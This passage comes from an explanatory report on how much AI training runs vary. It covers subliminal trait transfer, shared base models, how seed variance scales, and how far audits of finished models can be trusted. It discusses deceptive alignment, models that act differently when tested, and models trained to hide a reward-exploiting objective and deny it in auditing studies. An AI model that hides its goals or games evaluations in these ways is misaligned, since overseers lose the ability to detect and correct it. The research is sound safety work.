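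Feng and colleagues dispute this. They found that the smallest LoRA additions transferred the preference best once they had tuned the learning rate for each size. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a student with the smallest addition named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. But with 500,000 lists, training all the weights also transferred the preference strongly. LoRA therefore makes subliminal learning easier but is not necessary for it.

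Another of Nief and colleagues' objections still stands, because Feng and colleagues kept the student's background instructions the same after training. Nief and colleagues found that the preference largely disappeared when those instructions changed.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that a student model can pick up a teacher's preference without sharing the teacher's base, but that a shared base helps greatly when the student learns from number lists. The study compared each student with control students whose teacher had no special preference. In a model with 160 million weights, 97% of students that shared the teacher's base beat every control, and their probability of naming the teacher's preferred animal rose by a median of 35.3 percentage points. When teacher and student came from separate pretraining runs, with different starting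 weights and a different order of the same data, 19% of students beat every control, and their median rise was 0.8 points.

Tang and colleagues also tested 1B models from DataDecide, the collection used in the refusal study. The median rise was 9.6 points when the models shared a base, 3.4 when they came from separate runs on the same text, and 2.5 when the text also differed. As with refusals, most of the drop appeared with separate runs, and changing the text added little.

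Abilities can spread in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that could count letters with 97.6% accuracy wrote answers to unrelated instructions. A student with the same base trained on those answers and became better at counting letters, though it remained far below its teacher. A student from another model family scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of animal preferences between the OLMo and Qwen families in either direction.

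An important exception arises when developers train a student on the probabilities that a teacher assigns to every possible next token, which contain more information than the text alone. Tang and colleagues found that this method gave no consistent advantage to models with a common base, so traits could also spread between unrelated models.

When models built on the same base learn from each other's text, they become more alike than the shared base alone would make them, so their effective number falls further. Removing suspicious passages may not prevent this, because the text may not contain any. But most of the experiments on this effect involved harmless preferences, and Feng and colleagues consider it an open question which more complex behaviours can spread this way.

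### Which released models share a base?

The base an open model was built on is often publicly known. For example, Itzhak and colleagues examined fine-tuned versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, so the base of each is known. Schreiber and Goldstein found emergent misalignment in both DeepSeek-V3.1 and its base, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, but these are not two independent cases because one was built from the other. Two models from different companies that started from the same open base are not independent cases either.

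Outsiders mostly have to infer which base model a closed model was built on. SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches chips and AI, believes that OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 and the GPT-5 series were all built on base models from the time of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported this claim in *刚刚，OpenAI最大预训练模型Doug曝光* (2026) and noted that OpenAI had never confirmed it. The claim as worded could also mean that the models came from more than one base from that period.

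In November 2026, OpenAI published a measure of how well its base models predict text outside their training data. Raschka (2026) notes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that this text is computer code. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi interprets the figures as hardly changing between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improving from GPT-5.3 onwards.

We would expect a long period without improvement if several products shared a base, but it is weak evidence that they did, because two separate pretraining runs of similar quality would also get similar scores. GPT-4 and GPT-4o split text into tokens differently, so this flat stretch probably covers at least two bases. OpenAI has since trained other bases. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*, the company finished pretraining a model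 codenamed Spud in March 2026.

If SemiAnalysis is right that there was only one base, then assuming one pretraining run per generation overcounts the runs. Several generations of OpenAI products would count as one sample, and a trait of that base could have persisted through all of them. Users who saw the trait in o1, o3 and GPT-5 might mistake it for a general property of reasoning models.

Outsiders might be able to test such claims by comparing refusal profiles, which identified the right base every time in Chang and colleagues' experiment. But all of those models had the same kind of post-training, and nobody knows whether the method would work on products as different as o1 and GPT-5.

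### Choosing among candidates

A developer might reply that it does not release the first model it produces. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) describes modern post-training as taking a base model through many rounds of generating answers, scoring them and training on the result. A developer can test candidate models along the way and discard the bad ones.

Developers do reject models. OpenAI says it introduced an alignment evaluation that models such as GPT-6 Astra have to pass before employees can use them. Gulf News reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth the price after scrapping Astra upgrade* that in September 2026 the company dropped a planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it frequently ignored instructions, and released the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol a day later.

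This reply is partly right. A released model is not a random draw from the population of runs. If a developer can detect a trait and rejects the models that have it, the trait will be rarer in its products than in the population. But when all the candidates come from one base, the developer can choose only among the differences that post-training creates.

Suppose a developer trains ten 1B models and keeps the one that complies least often with harmful requests. In a bell curve, the best of ten is on average about 1.54 standard deviations better than the mean. If the ten come from separate pretraining runs, the standard deviation is 3.44 percentage points, so the best will be about 5.3 points better than the recipe's average. If they come from one base, the standard deviation is about 2.1 points, so the best will be about 3.2 points better than that base's average. But the base's average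 could easily be 2.7 points worse than the recipe's, which would cancel most of the gain.

For a yes-or-no trait, the difference can be much larger. If a fifth of a recipe's finished models are deceptive, the chance that all ten candidates from one base are deceptive is one in five when the trait depends entirely on the base, but about one in ten million when it depends entirely on post-training.

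Candidates may be even more alike than assumed in these figures. If each round of post-training starts from the previous round's winner, later candidates share most of their post-training as well as their base.

Developers can also select only for traits they measure. The most accurate of D'Amour and colleagues' BERT models were not reliably less stereotyped, and the branches that Lu and colleagues compared looked equally good until the next stage of training. A developer that wanted to select for traits that come from the base would need several bases to choose from, each requiring its own full pretraining run. Otherwise, it would have to change post-training enough to remove the unwanted trait. That might well work, but it would be changing the recipe rather than selecting among models made with the old one.

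## Does variation between runs disappear as models grow?

Most of the repeated pretraining runs described so far produced models with a billion weights or fewer, while MAI-Base-1 has about a trillion. A critic can accept that evidence and reply that only small models differ much from run to run. On this view, the standard deviation between runs falls towards zero as models grow, and the prediction interval for the next run shrinks to a point. Every run of a frontier recipe would then produce a model with almost the same refusal rate, and either all of these models would be deceptive or none would. A correct prediction about the population would also be correct for the developer's one model.

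If the critic is right, repeat training runs are least necessary for the models that developers hardly ever train twice. Theory and experiments both give the critic's argument some support.

### Why wide networks should agree

A network's width is the number of units in each layer. Each unit starts with random weights, but in a wide layer it contributes only a little to the output, and the random differences between units tend to cancel out. The average of *N* independent contributions has a variance proportional to 1/*N*. According to one theory of wide networks, the units in a layer keep behaving like independent draws during training, so at infinite width all random starting weights would lead to the same function.

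In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) tested whether networks of practical size come close to this limit. They trained image classifiers and language models at a range of widths, mostly without repeating data. They set the scale of the starting weights and updates using maximal update parameterisation, a rule that allows even very wide networks to keep learning new features. Networks that followed an older rule for wide networks did not show the same agreement across widths.

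The variance due to the starting weights fell in inverse proportion to network width. Early in training, wide networks had nearly identical losses and gave nearly the same scores to individual test examples. On CIFAR-5m, a simple image-recognition task, networks of width 128 behaved much like the widest ones throughout training. For similar behavior, ImageNet, a harder task, required a width of about 512, and predicting text from Wikipedia required about 4,000. These widths are realistic, since GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had a width of 12,288.

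The 1/*N* law also gives a rough estimate of the variation between runs at frontier scale. The number of weights in a layer grows with the square of its width, so a model with a thousand times as many weights and the same depth is about 32 times as wide. Its variance would be 32 times smaller and its standard deviation 5.6 times smaller. In Chang and colleagues' models, which have a billion weights, the standard error for predicting a single model's compliance rate from its recipe's average was 3.44 percentage points. If compliance followed the law, this would fall to about 0.6 points at a trillion weights. Some variation would remain, but a developer who knew the recipe's average could predict a new model's rate to within about 1.2 points. Larger models are usually deeper as well as wider, so the real reduction would be smaller.

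However, the law covers only the randomness of the starting weights. Vyas and colleagues found that, early in training, networks of different widths showed the same small fluctuations in loss when trained on the same data in the same order. The fluctuations came from the data, and extra width did not remove them. A different order would have produced different fluctuations, which might lead to a different model. In the refusal study, models that shared their starting weights but not their data order agreed no better than models from entirely separate runs. Removing the influence of the starting weights might therefore leave much of the variation in place.

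### Repeated runs from 14 million to 7 billion weights

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, added 45 training runs to Pythia, an open collection of language models. With the five existing runs, this gave ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions was mostly consistent between seeds. Only two of the 50 runs were clear outliers, and in both the training loss had suddenly spiked, which a developer would have noticed. But both were among the ten runs of the largest size, so the bigger models were not more reliable in this respect.

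The runs agreed less on individual answers. The team measured this with Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. κ peaked at about 0.7 early in training, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. If models choose each of four options equally often, a κ of 0.5 means that two models pick the same option about 62% of the time.

A second argument for convergence starts from the training objective. All runs of a recipe learn to predict the same text, and if they predicted it perfectly they would all assign the same probabilities. Larger models predict text better, so they should also resemble each other more. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, checked this on five of the Pythia seeds at each size. They measured how far apart two models' probabilities for the next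 token were, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) log [*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)]

Here *P*(*x*) and *Q*(*x*) are the probabilities that the two models give to token *x*, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. The measure is zero when the two distributions are identical.

The models became more alike at some stages of training and less alike at others. For about 16 steps, they all gave every token roughly the same probability. By step 256, they had learned how common each word is, which made them very similar. Between steps 256 and 2,000, they began to use context in different ways and diverged sharply, even though all of them were getting better at prediction. After that, they slowly became more alike again. The larger models did so faster, while the smallest finished training about as far apart as they had started.

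This trend supports the critic, but it was uneven. By the end of training, the models' predictions agreed well on common words and on function words such as "the", but less well on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare words, their predictions differed more than before training, when none of the models had learned anything. Text that reveals a model's dispositions may well resemble the rare cases more than the common ones, though Fehlauer and colleagues did not test this.

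The ten models that Madaan and colleagues trained are much larger, with 7 billion weights each. Their final scores were close together on most benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Questions | Average score (%) | Standard deviation between runs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (completing everyday scenes) | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.12 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 1,838 | 76.9 | 0.39 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1,165 | 39.7 | 0.87 |
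| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 11.9 | 1.75 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 100 | 78.8 | 2.04 |

The ten HellaSwag scores give a 95% interval of about ± 0.3 points for an eleventh run, so on this benchmark a prediction about the population also works as a prediction about the next model. But all ten runs used the same data order, so the table doesn't include any variation that comes from changing it.

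Smaller models trained on less text can vary more. Allen-Zhu (2025) reports in *Physics of Language Models* that changing the starting weights, the data order or both can move a benchmark score by 2% to 4% in models with 1.3 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens. This noise obscured differences between architectures that became clear in preliminary runs with up to 8 billion weights and 1 to 2 trillion tokens. This is consistent with noise shrinking with scale, although the differences themselves may also have grown.

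### Luck with the test questions

Part of the variation in benchmark scores comes from which examples are in the test. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the seed. Accuracy averaged 94.42% with a standard deviation of 0.149 points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. Jordan then split the 10,000 test images in half. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, because they had been lucky with particular images rather than being better classifiers.

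A standard formula separates this luck from real differences. Let *eᵢ* be 1 if a network gets test example *i* wrong and 0 if it gets it right. On a test with *n* examples, the variance of the error rate between runs is:

Var(ē) = (1/*n*²) Σ Var(*eᵢ*) + (1/*n*²) Σ Cov(*eᵢ*, *eⱼ*), where the second sum covers all pairs with *i* ≠ *j*

The first term comes from independent chance variation on individual examples and shrinks as the test gets longer. The second is positive if some networks tend to fail on many examples together, and a longer test does not remove it. For the image classifiers, the first term alone predicted a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the measured 0.149. Jordan estimated that the standard deviation would be only 0.033 points on an unlimited supply of similar images.

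Jordan also explains why the accidents occur. Earlier research had found that if 30% of a recipe's networks call each picture in some group a cat, about 30% of those pictures really are cats. The networks therefore disagree in proportion to how uncertain the answer is. For tasks with two possible answers, Jordan proves that if a recipe has this property, the variance in test accuracy between its runs is roughly its error rate divided by 2*n*, where *n* is the number of test examples. With an error rate of 10% and 10,000 test examples, the standard deviation is √(0.1/20,000), or 0.22 percentage points, even if all the networks are equally good.

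The differences between the 7B models fit this account fairly well. HellaSwag has about a hundred times as many questions as COPA, so luck alone should give it about a tenth of COPA's standard deviation. The actual figure is a seventeenth. The two tests differ in other ways, but much of COPA's 2.04-point spread could be luck, because it has only 100 questions.

The second term matters more for safety traits. A model that is generally more willing to deceive will do so in many test conversations, so its results on them rise together. In the earlier example, where one cluster of models deceives in 90% of conversations and the other in 5%, the standard deviation would stay near 34 points however many conversations the researchers added. Jordan found almost no such shared tendency in image classifiers on familiar images, which is strong evidence for the critic in that setting.

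The refusal study gives a different result. If compliance with each of its 3,212 requests varied independently between models, the standard deviation of the average could be at most 0.5/√3,212, or 0.9 percentage points. Chang and colleagues report 3.44 points, nearly four times as much, so independent variation cannot explain most of it. However, many of the requests reuse the same 91 jailbreak templates, so some of the excess could reflect differences in how models respond to particular templates rather than in their general willingness to comply.

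Jordan's conclusion also fails when the test differs from the training data. Among 1,000 classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs, the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 on sketches. Jordan does not know why. The BERT models in earlier experiments also had similar scores on familiar sentences but very different scores on unusual ones. Jailbreaks and tests for deception also put models in situations that their training data may not cover well.

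### Larger models that vary as much or more

Vyas and colleagues report that narrower networks drifted away from wider ones as training continued, and did so sooner on harder tasks. When they averaged the outputs of many narrow networks with different seeds, most of the gap to a wide network remained. The narrow networks were therefore worse in a consistent way, which makes it harder to predict large models from small ones but isn't evidence that large runs differ from each other. The drift does mean that the width needed to approach the theoretical limit grows with training. Frontier pretraining is both long and hard, and nobody knows whether a frontier model is wide enough for 30 trillion tokens.

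Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, measured seed variance directly at five sizes of BERT. They pretrained each size with ten seeds and fine-tuned every base five times to judge whether one sentence implies another. They then divided the average error into a systematic part, which is the same for all runs, and the parts that come from chance in pretraining and in fine-tuning:

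| Part of the error | Smallest model (BERT-Mini) | Largest model (BERT-Large) |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic | 0.203 | 0.111 |
| Chance in pretraining | 0.017 | 0.007 |
| Chance in fine-tuning | 0.036 | 0.043 |

Between the smallest and largest models, variance from pretraining fell by more than half, but variance from fine-tuning rose, so the total hardly changed (from 0.053 to 0.050). Systematic error shrank much more, so the share of errors due to chance rose from about a fifth to nearly a third. Zhong and colleagues found that fine-tuning variance rose on other tasks too, but the fall in pretraining variance was consistent only between the two largest sizes.

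The base model's share of the variance between runs in individual predictions fell from 32% at the smallest model size to 14% at the largest. If this pattern continues, the base will matter less in still larger models. By the formula for effective sample size, ten models fine-tuned from one base would count as about 2.6 independent models at the smallest size and 4.4 at the largest. A developer could then learn more about its recipe by repeating only fine-tuning, which takes less compute than pretraining. In Chang and colleagues' refusal study, by contrast, the base accounted for most of the variation in which requests a model refused. Their fine-tuning runs differed only in the order of the examples in a fixed course of safety training, whereas Zhong and colleagues trained BERT for a new classification task.

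Jordan found an extreme case of fine-tuning noise after training two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise when two sentences mean the same thing. The estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.21 points for BERT-Base and 2.08 points for BERT-Large, so the variance was about a hundred times greater for the larger model. This shows that a recipe that works reliably for one model can become unreliable for a larger one, and a developer who trains the larger model only once might not find out. It doesn't establish that variance generally rises with size, because Jordan treats BERT-Large's behaviour as a pathological instability, and earlier work suggests that a slower start and longer training can reduce it.

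### Image generators at four sizes

In the most thorough test of model size, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (*The FID Lottery*, 2026) trained image generators of four sizes with up to 25 seeds each. They scored every model by its Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far a large set of generated images is from a set of real ones. Retraining with a new seed moved the score 3.2 times as much as generating new images from the same model.

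Larger models and longer training improved the average score, and the absolute differences between seeds shrank roughly in proportion, so the relative variation did not shrink. At every size, and at nearly every checkpoint, the standard deviation across seeds was between 1% and 2% of the average score, with a median of 1.30%. At the end of training it was 0.74% for the smallest models, 1.24% and 1.72% for the next two sizes, and 1.42% for the largest. The variation was even greater when measured in training time. Among the largest models, the best seed needed only half the training to reach the worst seed's final score.

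The largest source of variation was the new random noise that the training method adds at every step. When only this noise varied between runs, the standard deviation was 77% of its usual value. It was 67% when only the starting weights varied and 51% when only the data order varied. These percentages total more than 100% because standard deviations do not add and the effects overlap. Dufour and colleagues argue that fresh noise does not fade with more training or average out in wider models. Language models lack this particular noise, but dropout, which Microsoft AI used for MAI-Base-1, also adds new randomness at every step.

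This is good evidence that variation does not always disappear as models grow, but weaker evidence about safety traits in language models. FID measures image quality, and 1% to 2% is a small difference for most purposes. The team also warns that its figure may not apply to other kinds of model or to much larger ones.

### Refusals at three sizes

Only Chang and colleagues measured how variation in a safety trait changes with model size across separate pretraining runs. For one recipe, they compared models with 150 million, 300 million and 1 billion weights. At each size, they calculated how much more similar refusals were between two models with the same base than between two from separate pretraining runs.

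| Weights | Correlation, same base | Correlation, separate bases | Gap | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.988 | 0.784 | 0.204 | 0.189 to 0.218 |
| 300 million | 0.981 | 0.770 | 0.211 | 0.198 to 0.224 |
| 1 billion | 0.985 | 0.814 | 0.171 | 0.160 to 0.183 |

The gap is somewhat smaller at a billion weights, which may be the start of the decline the critic predicts. But each size had only three base models, and the intervals account for uncertainty from the choice of requests, not seeds. With another three base models per size, the gap might have been larger at a billion weights.

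Extrapolations from these numbers vary widely depending on which sizes are used. If the gap kept falling at the same rate per tenfold increase in size as it did between 300 million and 1 billion weights, it would reach zero at about 170 billion. Using the rate between 150 million and 1 billion instead, it would reach zero at about 19 trillion, and at a trillion weights it would still be about 0.05, or 30% of its size at 1 billion. Neither is a serious forecast, since there is no reason to expect a straight line, but the difference between them shows how little can be inferred about frontier models from three small sizes.

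### Stable loss and unstable traits

Developers can predict the loss of a large run well, and the loss varies little between seeds. The traits may vary more, because the loss is an average over many tokens and a trait may affect only a few of them. Suppose two models differ only in whether they admit their own mistakes, and one token in 100,000 of the test text bears on this. If one model gives those tokens half the probability that the other does, its average loss is higher by ln 2/100,000, or about 0.000007, which is too small for a developer to notice.

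Benchmark averages can also hide differences between runs. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, overall accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.2 to 0.3 points, yet two models from different pretraining seeds disagreed on 10% to 11% of the examples.

Image generators and language models also reacted differently to rounding errors. Dufour and colleagues retrained one generator 24 times with every seed fixed, so that only rounding differed. The weights typically ended up 5% to 6% apart, but the standard deviation of the score was about a tenth of its usual value. In the refusal study, repeating a run with the same seed changed the pattern of refusals almost as much as using a new seed did. The type of model may explain some of this difference, but the measure may too, because a single quality score can stay the same while many individual responses change.

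None of this proves that traits vary at frontier scale. Loss can be stable whether or not traits are, so researchers have to measure the traits themselves.

### Traits that first appear at the frontier

Even if the variation in every trait eventually disappears, the largest models of the day could still vary in some traits. Suppose that a trait is absent from small models and universal in very large ones, and that the odds of a run having it rise ninefold with every tenfold increase in size. The variance *p*(1 − *p*) then rises and falls:

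| Size, relative to the point where half of runs have the trait | Share of runs with the trait | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 1.2% | 0.012 |
| 1/10 | 10% | 0.09 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 10 | 90% | 0.09 |
| 100 | 98.8% | 0.012 |

A researcher who trained ten models at a hundredth of the critical size would have an 88% chance of finding the trait in none of them, and might conclude that the seed doesn't matter. A developer training a model at the critical size would have a 50% chance of getting the trait. Two generations later, nearly every model would have the trait and the seed would again hardly matter for it, but newer traits might be reaching their own critical size. Frontier runs would then still vary, but in different traits each generation.

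Something similar may have happened with MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, in Madaan and colleagues' experiments. After 210 billion tokens, all ten 7B models were still close to guessing on its standard format, so their average scores differed little. A single 13B model improved suddenly after about 800 billion tokens. The small differences between the 7B models don't show how much the timing of that jump varies, and the team trained only one 13B model. Allen-Zhu also describes the learning of some harder reasoning tasks as unpredictable and sensitive to chance when the training data lack examples of intermediate difficulty.

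Where such a transition occurs depends on the training data as well as model size. In Zhao and colleagues' Qwen experiments, the split into two clusters occurred with fewer exam questions in the training data when the model was larger.

Deceptive alignment could be a trait of this kind. According to Hubinger, a model has to understand that it is in training before it can deceive its developers about its goals. The smallest models could not do this, so experiments on them would find no variation in deceptive alignment. But nobody has shown that the share of deceptive models rises gradually with size. If variation between runs shrinks as models grow, the odds might rise much more steeply than in the table, and a developer that makes its next model ten times larger could go from a population in which almost no runs are deceptive to one in which almost all are. The critic would then be right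 about all but an occasional generation.

### Repeated runs above 7 billion weights

None of these experiments repeated a pretraining run for a model with more than 7 billion weights. Companies may have done so without publishing the results. The ten 7B models were each trained on only 210 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of the number used in MAI-Base-1's main run. Madaan and colleagues tested the models' abilities, but not their refusals or honesty.

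Researchers rarely repeat a training run with different seeds, even at sizes where they have enough compute for some repeats. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, trained models with up to 7 billion parameters to test whether a short warm-up on artificial data helps pretraining. They used three seeds for two 3B configurations and one seed for everything else, including the 7B models.

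To test the critic's reply properly, researchers would need several pretraining seeds at each of several model sizes, with the largest well beyond 7 billion weights. They would have to give every model the same post-training, including reinforcement learning, and measure traits with enough prompts to distinguish real differences from chance. Repeating post-training on each base model would show whether variation from one stage, pretraining or post-training, disappears with size while variation from the other persists, as Zhong and colleagues' results suggest it might.

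A first step that needs no new pretraining would be to give Madaan and colleagues' ten models the safety training from the refusal study and compare what they refuse. This would extend the measurements from models with 1 billion weights to models with 7 billion. However, according to van der Wal and colleagues, those ten models' checkpoints were not publicly available in 2025.

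## Can auditing the finished model replace prediction?

Once a model is trained, its developer can measure its traits instead of predicting them. The finished model is fixed, and the developer can send it millions of prompts, repeat one prompt a thousand times, restart a conversation from any point and study the weights directly. If such an audit shows whether the model deceives its users, the developer no longer needs to know how many other runs of the recipe would have produced a deceptive one.

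### Traits that appear often

This reply is right about traits that appear often. In the earlier example, a group that knew a recipe's average refusal rate exactly could still predict the next model's rate only to within 19.6 percentage points. Sending that model 1,000 separate harmful requests would measure its rate to within about 2.8 points, however much other runs vary. If a model deceives its users in 5% of test conversations, there is a 99.4% chance that 100 conversations will include at least one deception, though the auditors still have to recognise it. An audit can also reveal a trait that no theory predicted, as when OpenAI's staff noticed the goblins in testing.

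Public benchmarks already exist for many known failures. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten of these failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with jailbreaks. They had AI agents try to reduce each failure in a small model and scored every attempt on three to five benchmarks. For all ten failures, the best-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Measuring and reducing these failures did not require a theory of how often training produces them.

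However, when the agents worked towards only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. A model can evidently do well on one test of a trait and badly on another, so auditors need several different tests to measure the trait itself.

### Clean trials and rare failures

Rare failures are harder to rule out. Suppose a model fails with probability *r* on each of *n* independent trials. The chance that it passes all of them is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record, we look for the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

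(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, after *n* trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion similar uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 54,000 | 0.006% | 56,000 |
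| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 1 |

The true number of failures could be zero in every row, but the trials cannot show that. The third row corresponds to a real test, a simulation OpenAI ran on more than 54,000 of its own Codex tasks before releasing GPT-6 Astra. Even if the model had handled every task perfectly, the result would have been compatible with tens of thousands of failures in a billion similar tasks. That many failures may be acceptable if each is a clumsy answer, but not if each is an agent breaking into another company's computers.

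The bound also depends on two assumptions that real tests often violate. One is that the trials are independent. If auditors make 10,000 prompts by filling in 100 templates, and the model always reacts the same way to prompts from the same template, the test amounts to only 100 independent trials. The bound is then 3%, a hundred times higher than 10,000 independent trials would give. Many of the requests in Chang and colleagues' refusal study shared templates.

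The other assumption is that the test inputs resemble the inputs the model will receive in use. Clean results on programming tasks place no limit on how often the model gives dangerous medical advice. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, so its failure rate in tests can be far below its rate in use.

### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

A developer can learn more from the same prompts by estimating how likely each one is to produce a harmful answer. A model's answers to the same prompt vary, so it may refuse 999 times in 1,000 and comply once. A test that samples one answer will probably record a pass, although the prompt has a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this chance the prompt's elicitation probability.

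Most prompts have a tiny elicitation probability and a few have a much larger one. As the number of prompts grows, so does the chance that one of them will be especially dangerous. Jones and colleagues found that this growth follows a regular pattern, which lets them extrapolate from a small test to a much larger deployment.

They first convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln *p*)

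They then take the ten highest scores in the test and note what share of prompts scored at least that high. In a test of 1,000 prompts, for instance, the share is 1/1,000 for the highest score and 2/1,000 for the next. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, the tails of many distributions approach one of a few standard shapes. For one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of this share falls along a straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores have this shape, so they fit a line with slope *a* and intercept *b* and extend it. The score that only one prompt in *n* will exceed is then:

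Q(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*

In terms of the original probabilities, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks −ln *p* by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000. The increase has reduced −ln *p* by a third, and extending the pattern gives:

| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the riskiest prompt |
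|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

The developer in this example would probably have seen no failures when testing 1,000 prompts, but could still predict that a million prompts would include at least one that often causes a failure.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of a harmful response among up to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they make a model look safer than it is.

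For most of these tests, the team measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than sampling many answers and judging each. In a smaller experiment with sampled answers, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the riskiest prompt would work more than half the time. The team also forecast how often different background instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions in multiple-choice questions. Those forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points.

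The method therefore goes well beyond the rule of three, but its test prompts must come from the same distribution as the prompts in actual use. Jones and colleagues note that attackers adapt their prompts to a model and that people use new models in new settings. The forecasts also depend on only ten prompts, so a different test set could produce a different forecast. The method also can't be used to predict a failure whose trigger is missing from the test. If a model misbehaves only when it gains access to a company's payroll, the ten riskiest prompts in a test without payrolls provide no evidence about that failure.

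### Searching for planted traits

Clean trials and forecasts both require auditors to know which behaviour they are looking for. To test how well auditors can find a trait nobody has described to them, researchers plant one in a model and let others search for it.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested an audit of a finished model in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit known errors in the reward models that score AI answers, and not to reveal this objective. Four teams of researchers then looked for anything concerning in the model without knowing its objective. Three teams found the objective. The team that failed was the only one without access to the model's weights and training data.

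A team that knows the answer cannot repeat such a game, and four teams are too few for a reliable success rate. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and used an AI agent to audit them. For example, one model subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another praises everything Anthropic researchers show it but treats other users normally.

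The team planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways, by training on either conversations that demonstrate it or invented documents that describe it. The models often confessed when asked, so the team then trained them not to, using either a weaker or a stronger method. Covering every combination took 56 models.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. After its investigation, it had to name ten possible behaviours, and Sheshadri and colleagues counted the audit as a success if any of the ten was right. They ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool:

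| What the auditor could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, and continuations of many automatically written texts | 58.0% |
| Chat, and answers that start with words chosen for the model | 51.6% |
| Chat, and transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Chat, and a change to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Even with the best tool, the auditing agent missed the behaviour in two audits out of five, and some tools made it perform worse. Models whose activity the team had altered to increase honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads. In other cases, the agent misread the evidence. One planted behaviour was to become increasingly peppy as a conversation went on. The Petri summaries described the rising enthusiasm directly, but the agent took it for sycophancy.

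Success also depended on how the team had trained the model. Averaged over the tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of audits when the team had trained the model on documents and used the weaker training against confession. The rate fell to 22.2% when the team had used conversations and the stronger training. In that hardest group, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over chat alone.

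*AuditBench* may underestimate what a frontier developer can do, because it used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a developer could use a stronger one for far longer. But it may also overestimate success. It allowed a generous ten guesses per audit, and the team planted each behaviour through narrow fine-tuning, which can leave easily read traces in a model's internals. A trait that emerges gradually throughout training may be harder to find.

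*How to train your model organism* (2026) suggests one reason why some planted traits are easier to find than others. It describes audits of clinical models with planted biases about race or gender. Auditors who could only prompt the models succeeded more often when a model openly used the bias in its written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79). Success rates from such models would poorly predict how often auditors succeed with a model that does not write out such reasoning.

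### What a clean audit changes

An audit that misses some bad models can still be useful, and Bayes' theorem gives the exact amount. Suppose an audit detects a trait in 75% of the models that have it and clears 95% of those that lack it. Let π be the probability that the model has the trait before the audit. After a clean result, the probability is:

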